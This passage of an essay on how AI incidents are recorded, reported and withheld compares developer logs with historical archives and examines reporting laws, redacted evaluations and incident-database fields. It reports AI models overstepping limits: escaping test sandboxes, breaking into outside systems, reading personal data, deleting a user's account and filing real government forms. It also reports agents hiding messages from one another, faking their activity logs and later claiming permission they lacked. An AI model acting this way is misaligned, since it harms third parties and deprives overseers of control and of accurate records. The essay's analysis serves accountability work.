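Adding the two numbers together would be a mistake. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm. Some were failed attempts, and others came from tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs of an experiment where the task couldn't be solved any other way. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. These would be useful information about the model,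 but if the environment were properly sealed, they wouldn't count even as near misses, because none of them could have hurt anyone.

However, an episode that is not known to have caused harm may still have caused some. Two of the organisations in the July report knew of no intrusion until Anthropic contacted them. Some of the recent episodes certainly affected people, since OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. To count the harms among the tens of thousands of episodes, somebody would have to sort them by what the model did, whether it could reach anything real, and what effect it had on whatever it reached.

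### What happened to the person afterwards

A developer's log usually doesn't record what happened to the people affected. In the January intrusion, the model read personal information about one individual connected with the organisation it had broken into, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The transcript can show which details the model read, but not whether that person ever found out or had to do anything about it.

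Opus 4.7 apparently deleted a real user's account during its attack. The deletion was one of about two thousand actions and played no further part in the run. The user may have lost nothing important, or may have spent weeks trying to recover the account. Anthropic acknowledges that it can be hard to tell from a transcript alone that any harm occurred. One of its monitors would probably have missed the research model's intrusion if the model hadn't remarked on the harm.

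This limitation is worse with chatbots. A user who dies and a user who loses interest look the same in the log, because in both cases the messages stop. If Adam Raine's parents had never opened his phone, a search of OpenAI's logs could have found his conversations about suicide without revealing that he had died.

The lender's log in the credit-scoring case would have a similar gap. It could show that people in certain postcodes received lower scores, but not what happened to those who were refused loans. It also couldn't show directly that the scores were wrong, because people who were refused never had a loan to repay.

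Other records can sometimes show what happened next, as they did when Ulrich compared Ballard's diary with the court files. The simplest method is to ask the people affected what has happened since. A developer could do this for the most serious cases in its logs, much as Suárez Val follows women who survive an attack. It might need to ask more than once, because the consequences can last for years, as they did for Ms. Williams.

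## Who decides what is logged, kept and shown

Developers found the 2026 intrusions in their own records because they chose to look. Historians have often depended on the goodwill of whoever owned the papers, but a company that runs an AI system has more control over its records than most of those owners had. It designs the log, decides when to delete it and which events count as incidents, and chooses what outsiders may read.

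### How logs differ from archives

In most respects, AI researchers are better off than historians. A computer can search hundreds of millions of transcripts, as Anthropic's did, whereas Yellin needed decades to find about 900 documents. Many of the people harmed are also still alive, so researchers can ask them what happened, which Ulrich could not do with Rebecca Foster. But researchers need to know whom to ask, and a chatbot's log identifies the user's account but often not the classmate or patient the user was asking about.

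Companies and governments can also still change what future AI logs contain. A legislature that finds today's logs inadequate can require different ones next year, whereas the officials who improved the census instructions in 1910 could not go back and question the women of 1890. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

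Worryingly, the same company may cause a harm, keep the log of it and decide who reads the log. Historians face a milder version of this problem. Cassandra Austen burned most of her sister Jane's letters, and somebody glued paper over Katherine Wilmot's. But relatives like these were mostly protecting a woman's privacy or the family's reputation, not hiding something they had done to her.

Ireland's Magdalene laundries are a closer precedent. Catholic orders of nuns ran them, and made women and girls work in them without pay. The last one closed in 1996. The orders kept the registers and have mostly refused to open the twentieth-century ones to historians. A state committee read them for a report published in 2013, but it had agreed to return the records and destroy its copies.

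Long before server logs existed, an institution could harm women, own the evidence and choose who read it, so the comparison with archives holds up better than one might expect. But evidence now disappears more easily. Logs are usually deleted on a schedule unless someone steps in to save them, whereas someone had to decide to burn a letter, and a register that everyone ignores can last for a century on a shelf.

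The owner of a record sometimes has less control over what is known because someone else has a copy or separate evidence. Jacobs's letters survived because Amy Post had received them, and Adam Raine's parents found his chats on his phone. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack by OpenAI's models. It detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A borrower with a low credit score has no such copy or evidence.

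### From the log to the public

Someone has to decide what the software records, much as officials decided that the census form had room for only one occupation per person. If the lender in the credit-scoring case logged each score without the borrower's postcode, nobody could find the pattern later.

AI agents can also interfere with the record. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer therefore needs a copy of the logs that its agents can't edit.

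Companies and lawmakers both set rules for how long logs are kept. OpenAI has ordinarily removed a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk AI systems, such as those that score people's credit. Neither rule applied to Anthropic's test transcripts, but both periods would have been too short to catch some of the cases Anthropic found. It discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days after its model sent it, and the January intrusion after about seven months.

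Keeping logs longer reduces users' privacy. In May 2025 a judge hearing news publishers' copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected on its users' behalf, and the obligation ended that September. People have good reasons to delete private conversations, but deletion also removes evidence that the company might prefer not to have. A company that sincerely cites privacy may therefore also benefit from the deletion.

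The company must then decide which logged events are incidents. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a Claude model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

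A company that counted only incidents that harmed a person could have left this one out. Voluntary guidance that three American federal agencies published in October would probably include it. The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's controls, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

The last decision is what to publish, and companies share some information with each other but not with the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have agreed to tell each other about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

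### A report with most of its best evidence removed

Companies can also let an outsider read the records but control what the outsider publishes. Anthropic does this by redaction, which means removing information from a document before others can read it. In October 2026 the company began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can instead read the material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

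The first large test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

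METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on the same terms. In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

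Anthropic's reason is believable, since evidence about how a laboratory speeds up its research would be useful to its rivals. But outsiders can't check that reason. They have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, because competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. Anthropic may think a leak is likely, but White doesn't say so in the letter.

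OpenAI limited its investigators earlier, before they collected evidence. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. These limits are harder to undo than redaction. Anthropic could still reverse its redactions because METR's evidence already exists, but nobody outside OpenAI has collected the evidence that the investigators agreed not to seek.

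METR's assessment of Anthropic concerned the pace of research rather than harm. But a company could impose the same terms on an incident investigation, and a victim would then have to accept the conclusions without seeing the evidence for them.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in their filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They can't simply redact these disclosures, and they may be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the disclosures cover the harms that AI systems go on to cause.

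The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the AIM and the AIAAIC, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. A human coder's labels agreed closely with the main model's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk in each.

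| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type in either filing.

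For 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, the filings covered the type of risk involved. They did so for only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, which include damage to democratic processes and to the public's sources of information. The researchers' explanation is that a failing product costs the company money, but when a harm is spread over a whole society, no single victim can hold the company to account. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

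The 44.5 per cent overstates how much the companies disclosed, because a filing only has to name the right type of risk to count as covering an incident. Almost half of the valid matches came from a general sentence about the company's AI. The share of incidents that companies never disclosed, 50 per cent, depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It falls to 42 per cent with seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26 per cent if a warning about any AI harm is enough.

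The study took all its incidents from public databases, so it can't show what happens to harms that the press missed. The filings it examined end in September 2026, just before Anthropic filed for its share offering, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's own disclosures.

A disclosure duty aimed at investors can also protect other people. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They suggest that public authorities could penalise companies for harms to outsiders, which would make those harms financially important. In the credit-scoring case, though, a regulator would first have to learn that the harm had happened.

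### What the law requires companies to report

Incident laws require reports on particular events, but they differ in who must report and how serious an event must be. Under the Californian law, a model is "frontier" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
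| What they report | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage and breaches of fundamental rights | Critical safety incidents, most of which require injury, death or catastrophe | The same incidents as in California |
| Deadline | 15 days for most incidents with high-risk systems, less for deaths | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A state office |
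| Must the developer publish it? | No | No | No |

California also has a $500 million threshold, raised from $100 million while the bill was before the legislature, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This threshold triggers duties other than incident reporting, such as publishing a safety framework. Brookings, a research institute, describes the duty to report incidents as applying to frontier developers in general. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline is 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

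The credit-scoring case would fall outside both state laws, because the lender did not develop a frontier model. In the EU it might have to be reported, since credit scoring is a high-risk use and discrimination can breach fundamental rights. But the provider could report the pattern only if it noticed it, and the EU is introducing the duties for high-risk systems later than those for general-purpose models.

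A Californian report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model (requirements reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database). These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The emergency office's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

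Neither state law has an equivalent to the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs. SB 53 does require developers who redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, and to describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. These requirements resemble the terms METR negotiated, but they don't apply to transcripts.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

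California did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* how a lawyer could conclude that the attack did not have to be reported. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

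The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. According to KQED, the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. On Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading, the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack rather than trying to elicit deception.

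They were less sure in July that the models had deceived anyone, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The finding that agents had faked parts of their logs came out in late August, after Snow's testimony, and makes it easier to argue that there was deception. The risk of catastrophe remains the hardest condition to meet, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise it slightly.

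The developer therefore has to know a lot about an event before it knows whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce that knowledge. A company that investigates less may also find fewer events that qualify. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

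### Near misses and the data to study them

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the governance research group GovAI, starts from the same failure. It notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the attack, but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

A GovAI brief recommends requiring developers to report near misses and incidents that happen during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones, and developers would have to fix the failures and share the lessons. The brief asks lawmakers to specify what data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent's actions back to it. To encourage early and candid reports, it proposes trying out a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies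 from some of the consequences of reporting.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Fifty of them can show which safeguard keeps failing, which is hard to learn from a single accident that may have had an unusual cause. A historian's experience helps least here, because people rarely wrote down what almost happened.

OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were already looking into tens of thousands of problematic episodes in September. If 30,000 of these were reportable and a state official spent one hour on each, the work would take one person almost 17 years at 1,800 hours a year. Arnold and Llerena would reduce this burden by letting companies combine and anonymise reports of less urgent events and submit them periodically. A total for each type of failure would be enough to follow trends, but the developer would still have to keep the transcripts so that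 someone could discover that two episodes had the same victim.

Privacy is a strong objection to keeping all customers' chats for years. A law could instead require companies to keep only the conversations their monitors flag, but then the record would include only harms someone had already thought to look for. Keeping a random sample as well would help find common harms but miss most rare ones.

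Test transcripts mostly record a model's actions in an artificial setting rather than customers' private conversations. A law could therefore require developers to keep them for several years with little loss of privacy, except where a model had taken personal data from a real system. The intrusions that Anthropic found all came from tests. Storing the transcripts would cost far less than the companies involved spend on computing. This seems the easiest of GovAI's proposals to defend.

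It is harder to answer the objection, raised by both McGregor and Hoefer, that a candid report could help a plaintiff. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries and concluded that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability. A body that punishes engineers, as victims need it to, would discourage them from reporting freely.

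They suggest running a voluntary system for the industry, like those in aviation, and a separate one through which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit. GovAI's safe harbour would fit the voluntary system. If it also kept the underlying transcripts out of court, families like the Raines would lose evidence so that engineers could report candidly.

### Harms that no central log holds

These rules can preserve only logs that a company has. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer then receives neither the prompts nor the output, and any log the software keeps is on the user's disk. The students in Almendralejo used an app, so its operator may have had records of the fake nudes. If a student had made the same pictures with a downloaded model, any log would have been on that student's computer, and the student would have had good reason to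 delete it.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. No developer would find such an attack in its logs. The evidence would be on the victims' machines, where investigators might not recognise that AI was involved.

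The computing power used in training is a poor basis for laws on recording harm, because a small model with access to a browser and a bank account can do more damage than a large one without them. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has. They would also collect reports from everyone involved in deploying a model, not only its developer. Those reports would probably still miss a teenager using a downloaded model at home.

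Even a complete log can leave out people who never used the system. The log of a face recognition search may include Alvi Choudhury's photograph and the score of the false match, but not his ten hours in custody. The Turkish news sites knew they had lost readers, and Google's logs might show the fall in traffic, but not which reporters lost their jobs. In such cases, the people harmed, or someone who deals with them, must supply the record.

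Other industries already collect reports this way. Wei and Heim describe how American information on pesticide injuries comes from farm workers, doctors, hospitals and poison control centres, among others. They also cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Schools, hospitals and legal aid offices could likewise report suspected AI harms. This might work fairly well for deepfakes or wrongful arrests, but it would work less well for credit scores, because a borrower can't tell a biased low score from an accurate one.

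## Filling a gap or marking it

Some harms would be impossible to trace even if developers kept every log and every school and hospital sent in reports. Historians of women often face the same problem, when only a name or a single sentence survives and there are no other sources to check. They disagree about how much they can responsibly write from so little evidence.

### When testimony needs explaining

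In *The Evidence of Experience* (1991), the American historian Joan Scott criticised colleagues who treated a person's account of her own life as the strongest evidence available. People describe what happened to them in the words and categories they have, and Scott wanted historians to ask where those came from. A historian who relies only on testimony can show that women lived differently from men, but not how people came to divide the world into those categories.

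One of Scott's examples comes from a memoir by the novelist Samuel Delany. In 1963 he walked into a New York bathhouse and saw, in dim blue light, a whole room of men having sex. He had thought of gay men as isolated, and the sight gave him a sense of their numbers and political power. Scott ends up preferring a reading in which Delany is interpreting what he saw, and the dim light is a reminder that the meaning of the scene was not obvious. A historian could instead read the passage as a hidden fact coming into view.

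Scott had already had a similar argument with Linda Gordon, who used the case files of Boston social workers to write about family violence. Gordon found women in the files who fought hard to get help against violent men. Scott doubted that the files could show this so directly, since social workers had written them and had influenced what the women could ask for. Gordon stood by her reading. She has the better case on what the women did, because a file can record a visit to an agency whatever the social worker thought of it, but the women's reasons are harder to recover.

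Alvi Choudhury first blamed his arrest on an officer's prejudice. His case fits Scott's argument well, because an editor can accept what he says happened to him and look elsewhere for the cause.

### A queen in the East India Company's files

Around 1815, after a war with Nepal, the East India Company took control of Sirmur, a small Himalayan kingdom. It removed the ruler and made his wife, the Rani, regent for their young son. She then announced that she would become a sati, burning herself to death as some Hindu widows did, although her husband was still alive. British officials needed her as regent, and they wrote to one another about how to dissuade her.

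The literary theorist Gayatri Spivak wrote about these letters in *The Rani of Sirmur* (1985). She argues that the Rani appears in the files when the Company has a use for her and drops out afterwards. Officials treated her threat as an administrative problem, so historians can't recover her own voice from their letters, and any who claimed to would be supplying it themselves.

Almost thirty years later, Moran (2014), in *‘The Rani of Sirmur’ Revisited*, objected that Spivak had made one queen stand for colonised women in general. Moran argues that a close reading of the same records reveals serious problems with Spivak's interpretation. He adds local histories and folk traditions to the British files, and portrays the Rani as a capable ruler who had more reasons for her threat than Spivak allowed. He also finds that Europeans and the Himalayan elite of the time held rather similar views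 of sati, which makes it harder to see the episode as a simple clash between two cultures.

Moran's sources don't give us the Rani's own words either, since a folk tradition is also somebody else's account of her. But some of the silence Spivak described came from the choice of files. A historian who writes that "the records are silent" should name the records she searched, so that later historians know where to look next.

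### Two girls on the *Recovery*

In June 1792 a British court tried John Kimber, captain of the slave ship *Recovery*, for murdering two girls. Two of his crew testified that he had killed the first, and the ship's surgeon described repeated floggings over several days. The second girl, whom the crew called Venus, came up only briefly. Questioned by Kimber's lawyer, the surgeon agreed that there had been a girl of that name. Asked whether she had been in the same state as the other girl, he answered, "Not that I know of." The jury acquitted Kimber of both killings, the second because there was no separate evidence for it.

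Saidiya Hartman, an American scholar of slavery, had written two sentences about Venus in an earlier book. In *Venus in Two Acts*, Hartman (2008) describes the story she had wanted to write. Venus and another girl are friends, and one holds the other as she dies. A sailor sees them and later says that they were friends. No such sailor appears in the evidence. Hartman then withdraws the story, admits that she had wanted to console herself, and leaves the girls as she found them in the records.

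Hartman calls her method critical fabulation. She starts from the archive, rearranges what the documents contain, tells it from disputed points of view and imagines what might have happened. She uses "might have" and "could have" to show that she is imagining. The method also requires narrative restraint, "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure". Hartman does not claim to have recovered anyone. She works from the same trial record that helped to clear the captain, and she says that no reading of it can bring the girl back.

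Hartman is careful about this, but the method depends on readers being just as careful. Many will remember the two girls in each other's arms more clearly than the surgeon's answers. Anyone who copied the sentence about the sailor without the pages around it would make him look like a real witness. The danger is greater in a database like the AIM, whose machine-written summaries may drop a "could have".

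### An advertisement for Jane

Marisa Fuentes stays closer to the documents in *Dispossessed Lives* (2016), a book about enslaved women in eighteenth-century Bridgetown, Barbados. She calls her approach reading along the bias grain, after the way cloth stretches when it is cut diagonally. One chapter begins with a newspaper advertisement for a runaway called Jane. Her owner wrote that she was short and spoke broken English, and that she had "country marks" on her forehead and back, a brand on one breast and a knife wound in her neck.

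Fuentes combines this with maps and other records of the town to imagine Jane's flight through it. The imagined route passes places such as the Cage, a jail where the authorities locked up runaways. Fuentes uses the route to show how the town itself frightened and controlled enslaved people.

Some of the steps are stronger than others. Jane almost certainly came from Africa, since the marks and the broken English both suggest it, and her owner had reason to describe her accurately because he wanted her caught. The brand is equally good evidence that someone had burned her. The wound shows that she had been stabbed, but the advertisement doesn't record who did it or whether it happened in Barbados.

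The inference that Jane walked past the Cage is weaker. The advertisement records that she left, but not which way she went or what she felt. A woman who had lived in Bridgetown for a while would probably have seen the Cage, so we can more safely infer that Jane knew about it than that she passed it that day. Fuentes presents much of the journey as possible rather than certain, and her argument about the town doesn't depend on which streets Jane took.

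An account can be doubtful even if each inference in it is reasonable. Suppose an account needs four inferences, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The whole account then has about a 41 per cent chance of being right (0.8⁴). A single confidence rating for the account would hide that the first inference is much more likely to be right than the whole, so each claim needs its own rating.

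### What a database can borrow

An imagined reconstruction can't count as an incident, however plausible. If editors added a likely victim wherever they suspected one, nobody could use the total, and companies would have a good excuse to dismiss the real cases. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) excludes thought experiments and speculative scenarios unless the source documents an actual event. It also requires editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

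Openly invented cases, such as the credit-scoring example, still belong in an argument, but not in a count.

A database can record that information is missing without guessing what it would have shown. Suppose a lender is known to score borrowers with an AI model, and no outsider has ever compared its scores across postcodes. An editor could check both facts. The AIID already has a category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". If somebody had alleged a harm, an editor could file the lender there and add a note that nobody has searched its logs. The note shouldn't add to the incident count.

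Most gaps are smaller and occur within an entry about a real event. AIID editors already mark some of them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026), on one of the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July, lists the victims as "unidentified companies" and includes a note that Anthropic did not publish the date. But such notes are optional, and Atherton and McGregor advise editors to use them sparingly. They also rightly discourage "Unknown" as a tag, because it conveys nothing and clutters searches. As a result, an empty field can mean that the source didn't give the information, that the editor didn't look for it, or that there was nothing to find.

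### The January intrusion as an entry

Anthropic discovered the January 2026 intrusion in its own logs after an earlier search had missed it. The intrusion is a good case for trying out more detailed database fields because almost everything known about it comes from one company.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was trying to break into a practice machine when it accidentally gave that machine the same network address as another. This cut it off from its target and made the exercise impossible. Anthropic reports that the model tried to end the run with a command, which failed because of a fault in Anthropic's set-up. The company says the model tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it had found a way onto the internet and onto a machine belonging to an outside organisation.

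A file on that machine contained a password that gave the model administrator access. The model collected more credentials, changed the settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its text allowance.

The entry below puts the usual fields first and adds six for the state of the evidence.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
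| Title | Early Claude Opus 4.6 Reportedly Broke Into an Outside System During a Cybersecurity Test |
| Dates | Happened in January 2026; Anthropic found it in August and disclosed it on 9 September |
| Developer and deployer | Anthropic, using an exercise built by its evaluation partner, Irregular |
| Harmed parties | An unnamed organisation; one person connected with it |
| Harm | Unauthorised administrator access, changed settings, exposure of personal information |
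| Who made the source | Software recorded the run; Anthropic, which trained the model, wrote the account of it |
| Who could have reported and did not | Anthropic held the transcript but had not recognised the incident; no public evidence of what Irregular or the organisation knew |
| What was searched | Anthropic's transcripts; no public account of a search of the organisation's own logs |
| What was withheld | The organisation's name, the exact date and the full transcript |
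| Confidence | High for the access; moderate for its extent; low for the model's reasons; no basis for judging the effect on the person |
| Whose account is missing | The organisation, the person and Irregular |

The row on who could have reported is the hardest to write fairly. Failing to notice a harm is different from noticing it and keeping quiet, and an entry that doesn't distinguish the two could falsely imply a cover-up. Anthropic had the evidence for seven months, but OODA Loop's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* describes the case as undetected until August. The affected organisation may have noticed a break-in without learning who was behind it. An editor should name a party here only if a source shows that it had the information, and should state whether it understood that information.

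Confidence also has to vary within the entry. Anthropic had little reason to invent an intrusion by its own model, so its account of the access deserves considerable trust. Its view that the case is no more severe than the other three deserves less, because the company calls that assessment preliminary and has an interest in a mild verdict. The number of victims isn't quite settled either, since the detailed account describes one organisation while Anthropic's illustrated overview mentions "third parties".

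The model's reasons are the least certain part. About 87 per cent of its reasoning passages described the targets as part of the exercise, and 1 per cent raised the possibility that they were not. When researchers asked afterwards, it claimed every time that it had permission. Its eight attempts to stop are more informative than these answers because they are actions. But they don't show that it was worried about the organisation, since it first tried to stop when it lost its target. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four intrusions, so an editor would need to revisit this row when METR reports.

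### Fields that already exist

The other widely discussed template is the OECD's. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible criteria from four existing systems, including the AIID and the AIM. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four systems and added 19 they considered essential. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

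| Proposed field | AIID | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the source | Author and publisher of each report | The submitter's role and relation to the incident |
| Who could have reported and did not | No field | No field |
| What was searched | No field | No field |
| What was withheld | No field, though an editor's note can mention it | No field |
| Confidence | No field; words such as "reportedly" | No field |
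| Whose account is missing | No field | No field |

An editor could put any of this into the AIID's notes or the OECD's box for additional information. But researchers can't easily count or compare free text that only some editors write.

Both systems come closest to recording who made the source, but both omit something important. The OECD's question is about the person who fills in the form. A university researcher who submitted Anthropic's post about the January case would give her own affiliation, and the form would not show that the only evidence came from the developer. The AIID attaches 16 reports to *Incident 1627*, but most of them are news stories about Anthropic's announcement, so they add much less independent evidence than the number suggests.

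The dates need similar care. Because Anthropic didn't publish a date for the intrusion in *Incident 1627*, the AI Incident Database uses 30 July, the day of the announcement. The database also publishes a chart of reporting lag, which it defines as the gap between the incident date and the first report. The gap here is zero days, although the runs that Anthropic reviewed went back to April. The database lists the January case under September, which would likewise hide a delay of more than seven months. Recording separate dates for the event, its discovery and its disclosure would fix this with very little extra work. It would also show how long a company took to notice a harm and then to tell anyone.

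An entry's account of the cause can also go out of date. The entry on the first three cases in the OECD's AIM attributes the unauthorised access to a malfunction caused by badly configured test environments. Anthropic revised its explanation eight days after the date on that entry. A dated confidence rating would at least show readers that the explanation was provisional.

Some of this has precedents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the quality of the information about each incident and its confidence in the classification. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes new fields for severity, causes and harms. But these fields describe the event, and a record could have all of them filled in without showing whether anyone had heard from the victim. A field for missing accounts would have let Jiao and colleagues discover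 the lack of children's own accounts with a simple search.

### The cost in time and errors

Editors don't have time to fill in these fields. If the six together took half an hour per incident (an invented figure), the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 would have taken 74 more hours, and going back through the 1,460 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted would take 730 hours. At 25 new entries a day, the AIM would need more than 12 extra hours of work every day, more than one full-time editor could do.

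A language model would be poorly suited to filling in the fields for the AIM. Given three articles, it can detect that none of them quotes a victim, but it can't determine from them whether a journalist tried to reach her. If the form requires an answer, the model may well generate a plausible one. A made-up record of a search would be worse than an empty field, because it would discourage anyone from doing a real search.

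It would be more sensible to use the full set only where the gaps matter most. The January intrusion would qualify, because the developer is the only source. So would an incident with an identifiable group of victims and no account from any of them. For other incidents, a short list of choices, such as "not sought", "sought and not found" and "withheld", would be enough for the main gaps. An editor could tick one in a few seconds, but should also be able to leave the question unanswered.

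Two editors may mean different things by a confidence rating of "moderate", and a reader may mistake it for a measured probability. Paeth and colleagues consider some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm unavoidable in this work. A short reason beside each rating, such as "company's account only", would probably help more than a finer scale.

People might also count the gaps as harms. An activist could add up every entry with a missing account and report the total as the number of silenced victims, when many of the people counted had never heard of the database. The field can show that an account is missing, but explaining why requires separate evidence.

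### People who did not come forward

Recording a gap can draw attention to someone who didn't want it. Hartman worries that her essay about Venus places "yet another demand upon the girl" by requiring her life to teach us something. Unlike Venus, most of the people in an AI incident database are still alive. A reporter who reads that the victim of a fake nude image has never spoken publicly may try to find her.

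Atherton and McGregor already advise editors to tag the group that suffered harm first, and to add a person's name only where it matters to the record. If a local story about a scam names an elderly victim, they suggest the tag "elderly scam victims" instead. People who sue or campaign in public can be named, so by this standard an entry could name the Westfield student who lobbied for new laws, but not her classmates.

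This protection is weaker than it looks, because the same guide requires editors to keep the full text of each news report unchanged. Editors would remove the elderly victim's name from the tags, but it would remain in the attached article, where a search could find it. Preserving sources exactly is a sound rule for historians, but a database could keep the complete text for researchers and show the public a version without the name.

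Leaving out a person's name may not be enough either. In the January case, the organisation's missing name also protects the person whose information the model read. If that person was one of only five employees, publishing the organisation's name would narrow the search to five people. An editor who later learned the name should weigh that risk before adding it, even though the organisation might have little claim to secrecy.

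Wei and Heim list the anonymity of reporters among the seven features that designers of a reporting system must decide on. Anonymity protects people who want to report a harm without giving their names, but not a person who never reported anything and appears in the record only because a company, a journalist or a classmate mentioned her.

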